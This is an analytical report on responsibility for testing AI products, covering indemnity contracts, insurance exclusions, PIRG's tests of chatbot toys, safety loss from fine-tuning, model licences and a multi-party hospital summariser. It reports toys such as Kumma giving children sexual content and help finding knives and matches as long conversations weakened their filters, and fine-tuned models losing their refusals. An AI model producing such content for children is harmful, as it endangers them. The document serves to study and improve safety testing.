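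For physical injury, Microsoft's terms put the obligation on the customer instead. They define "High-Risk Use" as any use in which an error or other failure of the service could cause death, serious injury or damage to property or the environment. The customer must design its application so that such a failure does not reduce safety below a reasonable and lawful level. It must also indemnify Microsoft, with no liability cap, against claims arising from the use, including claims that Microsoft was negligent.

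Suppose one of the leaflets gives the wrong dose of a medicine and a patient is badly hurt. Even if the company tested 5,000 leaflets for wrong doses and documented the results, Microsoft owes it nothing under the copyright commitment. If the patient sues Microsoft as well, the company may have to pay Microsoft's damages and legal fees. The test report might help the company show a court that it took reasonable care.

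A 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* told customers to test their applications thoroughly for undesirable behaviour, as appropriate to the circumstances. That would cover far more than copied text, including wrong doses. But the rule did not mention a report, and a customer that ignored it could lose access to the service if Microsoft found out. The copyright condition is narrower but probably more effective, because the customer has to produce evidence of testing to get paid.

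### Why copyright and not safety

Microsoft said it made the commitment because customers were worried about infringement claims. When it announced the commitment, authors had already sued OpenAI and Meta over training data, and Microsoft faced a class action over its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that the company was charging for its Copilots and that if using them created legal issues, "we should make this our problem".

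Smith's argument would apply equally to a patient who receives the wrong dose. Microsoft has not explained why it limited the indemnity to intellectual property, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

Fear of copyright claims probably threatened sales to almost every business customer. A bank and an advertising agency could both worry that a model had memorised someone's book, and neither could inspect the training data to find out. The same promise of indemnity reassured both, whereas a promise that the model gets medicine doses right would matter little to the bank.

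A developer can also check for copying across many products more easily than it can check for the risk of injury. A filter can compare a passage with known texts without knowing how the passage will be used. But whether a dose suggested by a model is dangerous depends on the patient, the other medicines and what the doctor does next, none of which the developer sees. A developer that promised to pay for all injuries would be insuring thousands of products it had never examined.

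Bargaining power may also have played a part, because customers who fear copyright suits decide whether to buy, whereas patients have no say in the contract. But hospitals and software companies also pay when patients win in court, so they have reason to ask for protection against injury claims. A developer could offer this protection for a defined use, such as summarising notes, if the customer measured omissions on a specified set of records and repeated the test after each model change. The developer would need to charge for the risk and check the evidence, which is much closer to an insurer's business than a software company's.

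### Insurance

An insurer could require such tests as a condition of cover or charge less to companies that run them. But in 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid the risk altogether. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that much of the American insurance industry uses. In January it introduced exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses sued for injury or property damage.

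The broadest of these, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising out of generative AI. A narrower form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury and leaves cover for bodily injury in place. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, Verisk wanted to let insurers exclude an emerging exposure in general. The definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create content or responses, so it would plainly include a note summariser.

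Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the exclusions are optional and that other policies, such as those for cyber incidents or technology errors, may still cover some AI losses. But by July, more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to the lawyer Alana McMullin in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Fenwick, another law firm, also finds that insurers are addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to cover it.

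A blanket exclusion such as CG 40 47 would remove the same cover from the summariser's maker whether it had checked 5,000 summaries or none. The maker would then bear the cost of an injury itself, which gives a solvent company more reason to test than a policy that pays regardless. If the company has few assets, injured patients may have neither an insurer nor a solvent defendant to pay them.

Some insurance does depend on evaluation. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, underwritten by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims resulting from an AI tool performing worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before offering cover because it needs a baseline to tell whether performance has fallen. For the summariser, the baseline could be the share of allergies it preserves on a fixed set of notes. The insurers would then stand to lose money if a new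 model omitted more allergies.

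## Chatbot toys built on general-purpose models

FoloToy, a toymaker based in Singapore, sells a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. In 2025 the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner chose another model. OpenAI's rules required FoloToy to keep children safe but did not specify a test or require a report like the one Microsoft demands before it pays a copyright claim. When researchers from an American consumer group bought a bear and talked to it in November 2025, it told them where to look for knives and discussed sexual fetishes at length.

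### The 2025 tests

The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) has published a report on dangerous toys every year for four decades. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes its first tests of toys that contain AI chatbots. PIRG bought a stuffed rocket called Grok (unrelated to the AI model of that name), a wheeled robot called Miko 3, a small plastic robot called Robot MINI, and Kumma. Robot MINI could not stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested.

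The researchers looked at inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls. To test content, they asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and asked in various ways about sex, drugs and violence. They asked some of these questions early in a conversation and others in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged this weakness in August 2025.

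| | Kumma (FoloToy) | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 (Miko) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages the maker gives | None | 3 to 12 | 5 to 10 |
| Model | GPT-4o by default, with others available | Unclear, but Curio shares data with OpenAI and Perplexity | Unclear |
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches |
| Longer conversations | Explicit sexual content | Refused certain topics throughout | Kept little memory of earlier questions |

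Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to deflect questions about sex, drugs and violence, although Kumma often gave some information first. In one longer conversation, a researcher talked to Kumma about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent ideas for a date, then mentioned "kink". Kumma described several sexual practices and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations, it raised explicit topics that the researchers had not mentioned.

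Kumma also gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match, and warned that matches are for grown-ups, after the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. OpenAI could not have monitored or prevented that conversation. FoloToy decided which models its customers could choose, so it was best placed to test the bear with each of them.

These tests show what the toys can produce, but not how often they produce it. The researchers were adults, the toys gave different answers to the same question, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask about sex the way its researchers did. *AI Toys Expose Children to Inappropriate and Dangerous Content* (2025), from the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the findings as a hazard because the news coverage described no actual harm.

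A second group of testers, from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its *AI Toys* (2026) reports that 27% of the toys' outputs were unsuitable for children, though that figure also depends on what the testers chose to ask.

### Suspension and return to sale

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a week of PIRG's report "for violating our policies", according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy stopped selling the bear, Kumma, for a time and changed it after an internal safety audit. By mid-December, FoloToy was selling Kumma again. PIRG retested the bear and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks, according to the news article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for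 discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

FoloToy fixed the worst faults in about a month. It could probably have found them before launch, since PIRG needed only the bear, a list of questions and some time. The retest does not show whether the improvement came from changes to the model, the bear's instructions or its filters.

It is unclear which model FoloToy's bear, Kumma, used afterwards. In 2026 FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, reports PIRG's suggestion that the claim may be false. He adds that FoloToy might have opened a new account under another name or be using a model that OpenAI offers for download. A parent who reads that Kumma passed a retest therefore cannot tell whether the bear on sale uses the model that PIRG tested.

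### Different rules for children and for businesses

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), US senators cite OpenAI's guidance that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13 and may produce inappropriate output. They ask why OpenAI would work with Mattel, the maker of Barbie. Meta and xAI also set a minimum age of 13 for their chatbots, and Anthropic sets it at 18.

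Businesses could still build products for children on OpenAI's models. When PIRG asked about this, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which required companies to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content. It also said it gives companies tools to detect harmful content and monitors its services for violations. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toymakers had to use those tools.

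OpenAI's two rules are compatible in principle. A toymaker can restrict the topics, add filters and show parents the transcripts, which could make a toy safer for a five-year-old than ChatGPT. The toys Grok and Miko 3 refused most of PIRG's questions about dangerous objects. But the arrangement relies on every toymaker doing this work properly. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Landymore that AI companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

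Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys online whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models. Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* names Miko's robots and BubblePal, a device for stuffed animals, among the products using Gemini. Some sellers may be exaggerating, because a famous model's name helps sell a toy. But Murray and colleagues also found a case study, published by Google, that seemed to imply Gemini helps provide the safeguards in Miko's products. The case study does not prove that Miko broke a rule, because Google's large cloud customers may have different terms from developers who use the ordinary Gemini API.

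Google's ban could make testing harder if Google does not enforce it. A toymaker that ignores the ban has a reason not to tell Google that its users are children, and Google would need to know that to check the toy's safeguards. Under OpenAI's approach, a toymaker could at least ask openly for help.

### PIRG's sign-up test

In March 2026 PIRG published a test of how easily a toymaker could get access to a model. Its researchers applied to five model developers as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." According to Landymore, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and requested just basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors.

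PIRG then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms (Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's), in less than 15 minutes each, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Anthropic's questions did not prevent the researchers from building the bear. PIRG also found more than two dozen toys whose sellers advertised them as running on leading AI models, according to the same article.

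The test covered only the first few minutes of a customer's relationship with a model developer. PIRG did not sell its simulated bear, so the developers had no conversations with real children to monitor, and some developers might have intervened later. Quick sign-up also lets a student or a two-person company try an idea in an afternoon, and a developer that investigated every applicant would lose many harmless customers.

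Developers could ask customers whether their product is for children with very little effort. Cross told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. The developer could then send those customers specific guidance, monitor them more closely or ask for test results before launch. Some toymakers would lie, but a false answer would make it easier for the developer to close their accounts.

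### The 2026 tests

PIRG tested seven toys for its next annual report, in November 2026. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. But the AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal from GoLabs, gave a ten-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three, gave sexual advice and instructions for finding bleach and batteries. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations continued, the same weakness PIRG had found in Kumma a year earlier.

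PIRG had already reported sexually explicit answers from Alilo's bunny in 2025. Alilo told NBC News that December that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny gave such answers again in 2026. FoloToy fixed its toy after an outsider's test, whereas Alilo made no adequate fix. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI had cut off FoloToy's access. According to the article on the December 2025 retest, OpenAI had seen no API traffic from Alilo's domain, so it had no obvious account to suspend. The bunny may have used another company's model or reached OpenAI's through an intermediary. This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of only two companies.

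Tests of what a toy says would miss some problems. PIRG found that a Ropet robotic pet photographed a researcher in a mode that Ropet says prevents new photographs. In the 2025 tests, a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if he left, and it replied that it "would feel very sad". A toymaker can count such answers, but a few weeks of testing cannot show whether hearing them for years affects how a child makes friends.

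### Retailers and California's ban

On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent testing shows they are safe. The coalition had counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three while giving its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon first replied that it requires outside sellers' products to comply with the law.

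By 2 December Amazon was removing most of the toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that brands selling AI toys on Amazon must now get advance approval and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Walmart and Macy's also stopped selling such toys, according to *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026). *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that eBay had not followed by 2 December.

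A large retailer can impose a testing condition that the model developer left out of its own contract. If Amazon asked each brand for a report on an hour-long conversation, a toymaker would have to run that test or lose a major sales channel. But Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group that helped organise the letter, told Giella it was still unclear how Amazon would approve toys. A toymaker also gains little from careful testing if retailers remove its products along with everyone else's. The removals covered toys from Curio and Miko, which had deflected most of PIRG's questions in 2025, as well as those from GoLabs and Alilo.

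*When a toy becomes a friend* (Belsky, 2026) reports that a new California law will pause sales of AI chatbot toys to children under 16. The ban will last four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. It will probably begin on 1 January 2027, the usual starting date for California laws passed in 2026. Consumer advocates want other states to ban the toys too, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

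A ban protects children from toys that nobody has tested, and from effects that no test before launch could detect. It also keeps good toys off the market. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which a chatbot helped primary school pupils learn English, although they prefer specialised educational systems to the general-purpose chatbots in today's toys. Four years might be long enough to write a testing standard, but the ban gives toymakers little reason to improve products they cannot sell in the state. Sellers may also try to avoid the ban by labelling toys for older teenagers, as many of the Amazon listings already did.

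### Who should have found the fault

FoloToy had the clearest duty to test Kumma. OpenAI required it to keep minors safe, and a toymaker can hardly do that without finding out what its toy says to them. American law requires toys to meet more than 100 tests and safety standards covering matters such as lead, small parts and sharp edges, and an independent tester must certify the results. As Tangermann notes, no such rules require toys to have safeguards against inappropriate conversations.

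FoloToy was also free to hold long conversations with its own bear, and PIRG, which had bought the toy and asked ordinary questions, was free to do the same. OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" applies to people who use its services under its terms, so it probably did not cover those conversations. It is less clear whether PIRG was free to run the sign-up test, because it had to accept the developers' terms before it could build anything.

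FoloToy had the bear and its instructions and could have read OpenAI's public warning about long conversations, so it had most of the information it needed. Parents had much less. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations and experts complained that buyers of AI toys receive "limited information" about how the products work, according to Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026).

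If a child had burned herself after following the bear's instructions, her family might have had to sue a toymaker on another continent. If the family had sued OpenAI over the conversation instead, OpenAI's standard agreement would have required FoloToy to cover OpenAI's losses. FoloToy's failure did lead to a suspended account and lost sales, but only after PIRG published its findings.

FoloToy was responsible for testing Kumma, but either did not test it or tested it badly. OpenAI contributed to the problem by not specifying a test, so FoloToy could launch the bear without producing any evidence of testing. The choice of models makes the problem worse, because even a thorough test with GPT-4o would not have covered Mistral Large.

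OpenAI says it does not leave child safety entirely to its customers. In its reply to PIRG's sign-up test, it said that its rules on minors apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers (programs that automatically flag suspect content) to help prevent harm to minors. OpenAI's quick suspension of FoloToy supports its claim that it acts against developers who break the rules. The classifiers may also have stopped other toys before anyone outside OpenAI noticed, and the public would hear only about the failures.

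PIRG's researchers held explicit conversations, some up to an hour long, with FoloToy's bear Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's model. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG's report came out. Either the classifiers missed the conversations or nobody acted on the warnings soon enough.

A likely difficulty is that the text a classifier checks may not show who is speaking. The same discussion of sexual practices might be acceptable in an app for adults but not in a teddy bear. Unless the bear's instructions show that it is a toy, the model developer has to learn this from the customer. If OpenAI asked at sign-up whether a product was for children, it could apply stricter classifiers to the toys and require a test report before they went on sale.

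## Fine-tuned models and the licences they come with

Unlike a toymaker that connects a bear to GPT-4o, a fine-tuner changes the model itself. Training on new examples adjusts the model's weights, which can change its answers even to questions unrelated to those examples. The developer's safety results therefore come from a different model than the one the fine-tuner's customers use. Whether anyone has to test the new version depends mostly on the model's licence, or on the terms of the company whose servers did the training.

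### How further training changes a model's behaviour

As Goh and colleagues noted, fine-tuning a model on harmless examples can weaken its safety training, including its refusals of dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two models further on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of instructions and helpful answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after this training, covering uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the answers that scored 5, the most harmful. They suggest that a model may partly forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

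Those models are now old, but a recent medical study found a related problem. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a version trained further on medical texts. The researchers gave each model a tidy version of a case and then a messier one. In some of the messier cases, for example, the patient denied drinking although blood tests pointed to alcohol, and in others the patient described the symptoms in everyday language. The researchers also changed details that should not affect the diagnosis, such as the patient's sex or whether they lived in a city.

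| Study | Model and new training data | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | Harmful answers | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | Harmful answers | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | Harmful answers | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | Harmful answers | 0.6% | 12.1% |
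| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medical texts | Correct judgments reversed when the patient contradicted the evidence | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medical texts | Correct judgments of urgency reversed by everyday language | 21.1% | 29.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, medical texts | Pairs of cases with biased judgments | 15.0% | 32.5% |

The medical results rest on few cases. The 50% is 14 reversals among the 28 tidy cases that the fine-tuned model had judged correctly, and the 27.3% is 9 out of 33. Any one of these differences could be due to chance. Clinicians from a single institution wrote the cases, and a language model judged the answers. Shen and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they say the scores on tidy cases gave no warning of the problem, because the fine-tuned model judged five fewer of the tidy contradiction cases correctly. But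 a company could easily have overlooked such a small drop.

Medical training does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to give one patient another's medication. Seven of the 14 medical models carried out fewer harmful instructions than their counterparts, and the overall difference was not significant. Even within Google's MedGemma family, the smaller model did worse than its counterpart and the larger one did better. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a model's medical training whether it became safer, so somebody has to test it.

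Checks on the training data or on how well the model does its job can miss a loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety, and points out that filters for harmful text would let such examples through. *SPQR* (2025) tested image generators and found that picture quality often stayed stable or improved after fine-tuning while harmful output returned.

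In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their models less safe. They also found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores. A fine-tuner that tests one version and then retrains with slightly different settings cannot assume the first result still applies.

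### Licences for downloadable models

Meta allows developers to retrain its Llama models and distribute the results. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company that distributes its own version must begin the model's name with "Llama", include a copyright notice, obey the law and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The licence for Llama 2 required distributors to give recipients a copy of the agreement. None of these conditions requires safety testing. The use policy requires developers to tell users about their systems' known dangers, but this gives a fine-tuner little reason to look for unknown ones.

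Meta also lets developers fine-tune Llama for languages it does not officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the use policy. Llama 4 officially supports 12 languages for text. If a company trains it to summarise notes in another language, the company cannot assume that Meta's tests covered that language. Meta's permission does not depend on the company running its own tests.

Apache 2.0, a general open-source licence, requires even less. Alibaba uses it for Qwen3 models, and OpenAI uses it for its downloadable gpt-oss models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a permissive licence, whose main obligation is to credit the original source. Anyone who changes the files and passes them on must say that they changed them, but need not say how the model's behaviour changed or whether anyone tested it again.

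Both licences leave fine-tuners well placed to test. A company with the weights can run as many tests as it likes on its own computers, and the developer can't stop it by suspending an account. The company can also keep the original model for comparison. Outsiders can do the same if the fine-tuner publishes its weights, which is how Nakao and Takemoto could compare many medical models with their counterparts.

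A licence could require safety testing. Qi and colleagues suggest that a developer could define safety checks that every fine-tuned version must pass before release. The developer would not need to foresee every use, because the checks could cover behaviour that matters in most products, such as refusing dangerous requests. But Qi and colleagues concede that such terms may be hard for developers to monitor and enforce. A developer that imposed them would also compete with models licensed under Apache 2.0, which does not require testing. For now, a fine-tuner's duty to retest usually has to come from its contracts with customers, although European rules put some of a developer's duties on companies that modify a model heavily enough.

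### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some companies fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They upload examples to OpenAI or Microsoft, which trains the model and runs it for them. The provider can then examine the training data, test the new model and refuse to make it available.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes how the company trains and tests models for customers. A customer can upload as few as ten examples. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including violence, hate and instructions for self-harm. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. OpenAI's *Safety checks* confirms that the company checks all fine-tuned models.

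Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft screens the training examples for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm before training begins. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same kinds of content. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable", so a hospital could not later learn from Microsoft's records how close its supplier's model had come to failing.

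These checks address the problem Qi and colleagues found, because the provider tests the version the customer will use. They do not replace a test of the finished product. A note summariser that omits every penicillin allergy could pass all 13 of OpenAI's categories, since none of them covers omissions. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their use.

A provider's checks can also block legitimate work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a customer reports that Microsoft rejected a training job because some of the examples contained violence. The customer needed those examples to build a classifier. The customer's organisation already had approval to change the content filters on finished models, but the training check still applied. A company that trains a summariser on emergency department notes might have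 the same problem.

The forum post *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes another customer who retrained an OpenAI model with a dataset and settings that had passed earlier, but this time failed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. A fine-tuner has little control over a test that the provider can change, and may not know whether a different result is due to its own model or the test.

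Few companies will be able to rely on OpenAI's check for much longer. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will stop training new models for existing ones on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are built on, which for versions of GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January 2027. A company whose summariser runs on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 must choose another model and test the product again by then. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that date, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance requires less. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another product, Promptfoo.

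Other providers still offer hosted fine-tuning. Microsoft, for example, extended its service for GPT-4o and set the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of one GPT-4o release at 31 March 2027. But some of OpenAI's customers will probably move to downloadable models, for which no provider runs a compulsory check.

Once a company downloads the weights, the developer cannot see what data the company trains them on, test the fine-tuned model or switch it off. Microsoft keeps that control on one of its hosted services by not letting customers download fine-tuned models. But downloading has an advantage for testing, because the weights do not change unless the company changes them. A hospital that tests a downloaded model in March can still be using the same model in June.

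### What derived models document

Most fine-tuners who share their models do so on Hugging Face, a website that hosts more than a million models. Publishers can describe each model on a page called a *model card*. A company choosing a fine-tuned model may have no other record of how it was trained or tested.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined the records of about 98,000 Hugging Face models. About 73% of the records listed a licence and 39% a training dataset, but fewer than 10% included an assessment of safety risks. These figures cover models in general, so the rates for fine-tuned models may differ.

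*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a language model to check 388 descriptions of models derived from one small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, for documentation of the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety aims or measures. At most 26, or about 7%, documented all four. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers had already used a keyword filter to select the descriptions. A description could also count as documenting safety without reporting a test.

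A third count, in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), is more encouraging. About 65% of 100 model cards mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially. The sample was much smaller, and a passing mention is easier to provide than a risk assessment. Such counts vary a lot with the sample and the method. For example, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets, compared with 39% in the larger measurement.

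Even a detailed model card can mislead if its safety results come from tests of an earlier version. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) left derived models out of its sample because their cards often extend the base model's card. A fine-tuner can therefore publish new weights under the original developer's test results without intending to deceive anyone. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card that applies to only one release. Anyone who fine-tuned or redistributed the model would have to update or replace the card with new evaluations, so readers could at least see when a test was missing.

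Licence terms also get lost when models are reused. Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from training data to models and then to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They collected records of 1.6 million models and found about 136,000 GitHub projects that used at least one of them. When a model had a licence written specifically for machine learning that restricts how people may use it, only 0.4% of the projects kept that type of licence. By their count, 35.5% of the uses of a model in a project broke the model's licence.

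The 35.5% figure depends on a disputable reading of the licences. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must include the model's original terms even if its own code has a different licence. When they applied a European Commission tool's compatibility rules to the same links, they found violations in only 3.2%. Many of these applications may download the model when they run, so their developers could argue that they never redistributed it. The study also did not follow licences from a model to its fine-tuned versions, where the rate could be different.

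Meta's licence and Apache 2.0 do not require a new safety test, so passing on a fine-tuned model without their terms does not remove a duty to test. However, it can remove the record of which model a product contains. A hospital that hears of a flaw in a base model may then not know that its summariser is affected.

### A chain of four parties

Suppose the hospital's summariser starts from a downloadable model, and four organisations work on it in turn. The letters mark the versions.

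| Party | What it does | What it tests | Version tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Releases model A under Apache 2.0 | Harmful requests and false statements | A |
| Research group | Trains A on medical textbooks and publishes the result, B | Medical exam questions | B |
| Summariser's maker | Trains B on 4,000 notes with good summaries to produce C, then compresses C into D so that it runs on the hospital's computers | Clinicians compare 500 summaries with the notes and count missing allergies | C |
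| Hospital | Connects D to its patient records | Doctors read 30 summaries of tidy sample notes | D, before the connection |

All four parties tested their work, but nobody put harmful requests to any version after A, counted missing allergies in D, or tested the finished product on the hospital's real notes. If the research group's model card repeats the developer's results, the summariser's maker may believe that B refuses harmful requests as reliably as A did.

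Compressing a model can change its behaviour. Shen and colleagues also tested a compressed Qwen model, which correctly judged the urgency of 39 of 40 tidy cases. Real patient notes are full of irrelevant detail, and when the researchers added such detail to other cases, the model's score for extracting the important facts fell by 60%.

The maker has an understandable reason not to repeat its test, since comparing 500 summaries with the notes would take clinicians about 83 hours if each comparison took ten minutes. A faster method would be to run the same 500 notes through both C and D and have clinicians read only the cases where the two summaries differ on allergies or medicines. This could miss some errors that both versions make, but the clinicians have already looked for those in C.

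The hospital could require this in its purchase contract. The test report would have to include the model file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters it. The hospital could then confirm that the maker had tested the file it delivered. The clause would work no matter how many organisations had changed the model earlier, and none of them would have to sign anything. The hospital would still need to test the product on its own records.

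Renting computing power from a platform brings in a fifth party, but it does not necessarily add another safety test. Databricks, which hosts models from several developers, makes its customers responsible for complying with each model's licence and any use policy. A customer that hosts a Llama model there still has to follow Meta's conditions, which do not require a safety test.

### Whether fine-tuners can do the testing

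The case for making fine-tuners responsible for safety testing starts with the developers' argument that they cannot test an application they have never seen. If the model is downloadable, the developer may not even know the application exists. The fine-tuner has the final weights and earns the money if its changes succeed.

A small company can do some of the testing. Qi and colleagues used only 330 harmful requests and had another language model score the answers. A fine-tuner could run a similar set on its base model and its own version, then investigate any large increase in harmful answers. It should repeat the test whenever it retrains, because Fraser and colleagues found that the scores were unstable.

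Qi and colleagues ask for much more. In their example, an education company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app must make "the same safety investment as the original model". No small company could match what OpenAI spends on safety. It would be more realistic to expect the tutoring company to test thoroughly for the harms its pupils could plausibly face, and to repeat the developer's general tests where these are public.

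Many fine-tuners could not reasonably meet a licence requirement to test their models for safety. Some are students or hobbyists who publish models for free, sometimes under pseudonyms. They may not know how to test for safety, could not pay clinicians to read a model's summaries, and have no contract with the companies that later use their work. The developer might not be able to find fine-tuners who ignored the requirement, and copies of their models could stay in circulation even if it did.

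A developer can learn who its users are by asking them to identify themselves and accept terms before downloading the weights. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends contracts or controlled access of this kind to rights holders who need people further down the chain to comply. But this identifies only people who download from the developer, not those who get a copy from another fine-tuner. It also does not give a hobbyist the money to test.

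For a commercial product, the duty to test is better placed on the first company that sells it. The summariser's maker can test the model regardless of who trained the earlier versions, and the hospital can refuse to pay without a test report. If the maker finds the research group's model too poorly documented, it can start from a different one. The arrangement fails when a hospital downloads a free model and builds the tool itself, because there is no seller and the hospital has to do all the testing.

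It is also uncertain whether the original developer would have to pay if fine-tuning removed its safeguards. Qi and colleagues doubt that anyone would clearly be liable under 2023 law, and suggest fine-tuning might break the causal link to the developer. A developer that expects to escape liability has less reason to build safeguards that survive further training.

Yet a developer can test how well its safeguards survive fine-tuning without knowing what customers will build. Before release, it could fine-tune its own model on several common, harmless datasets, repeat its safety tests and publish both sets of scores. *SPQR* argues that safety training should have to withstand this kind of routine fine-tuning. A fine-tuner could then choose a model whose refusals held up well, though it would still have to test its own version.

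## AI agents assembled from several companies' parts

So far the hospital's tool has only written text for a doctor to read. Suppose its maker turns it into an *AI agent*, a system that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. The agent reads a patient's notes, writes the summary, books a follow-up appointment and emails the patient.

The model is now one part among several. Instructions tell it how to behave. Tools are programs it can call in order to act, for instance to send an email. Connectors link it to outside data and services, and memory keeps facts from earlier tasks. Several companies may supply these parts, each under its own contract, as in this invented example:

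| Part | Supplier | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Model developer | Developer's terms, accepted by the maker |
| Platform and memory | Platform company | Platform's terms, accepted by the maker |
| Instructions | The maker | Purchase contract between the maker and the hospital |
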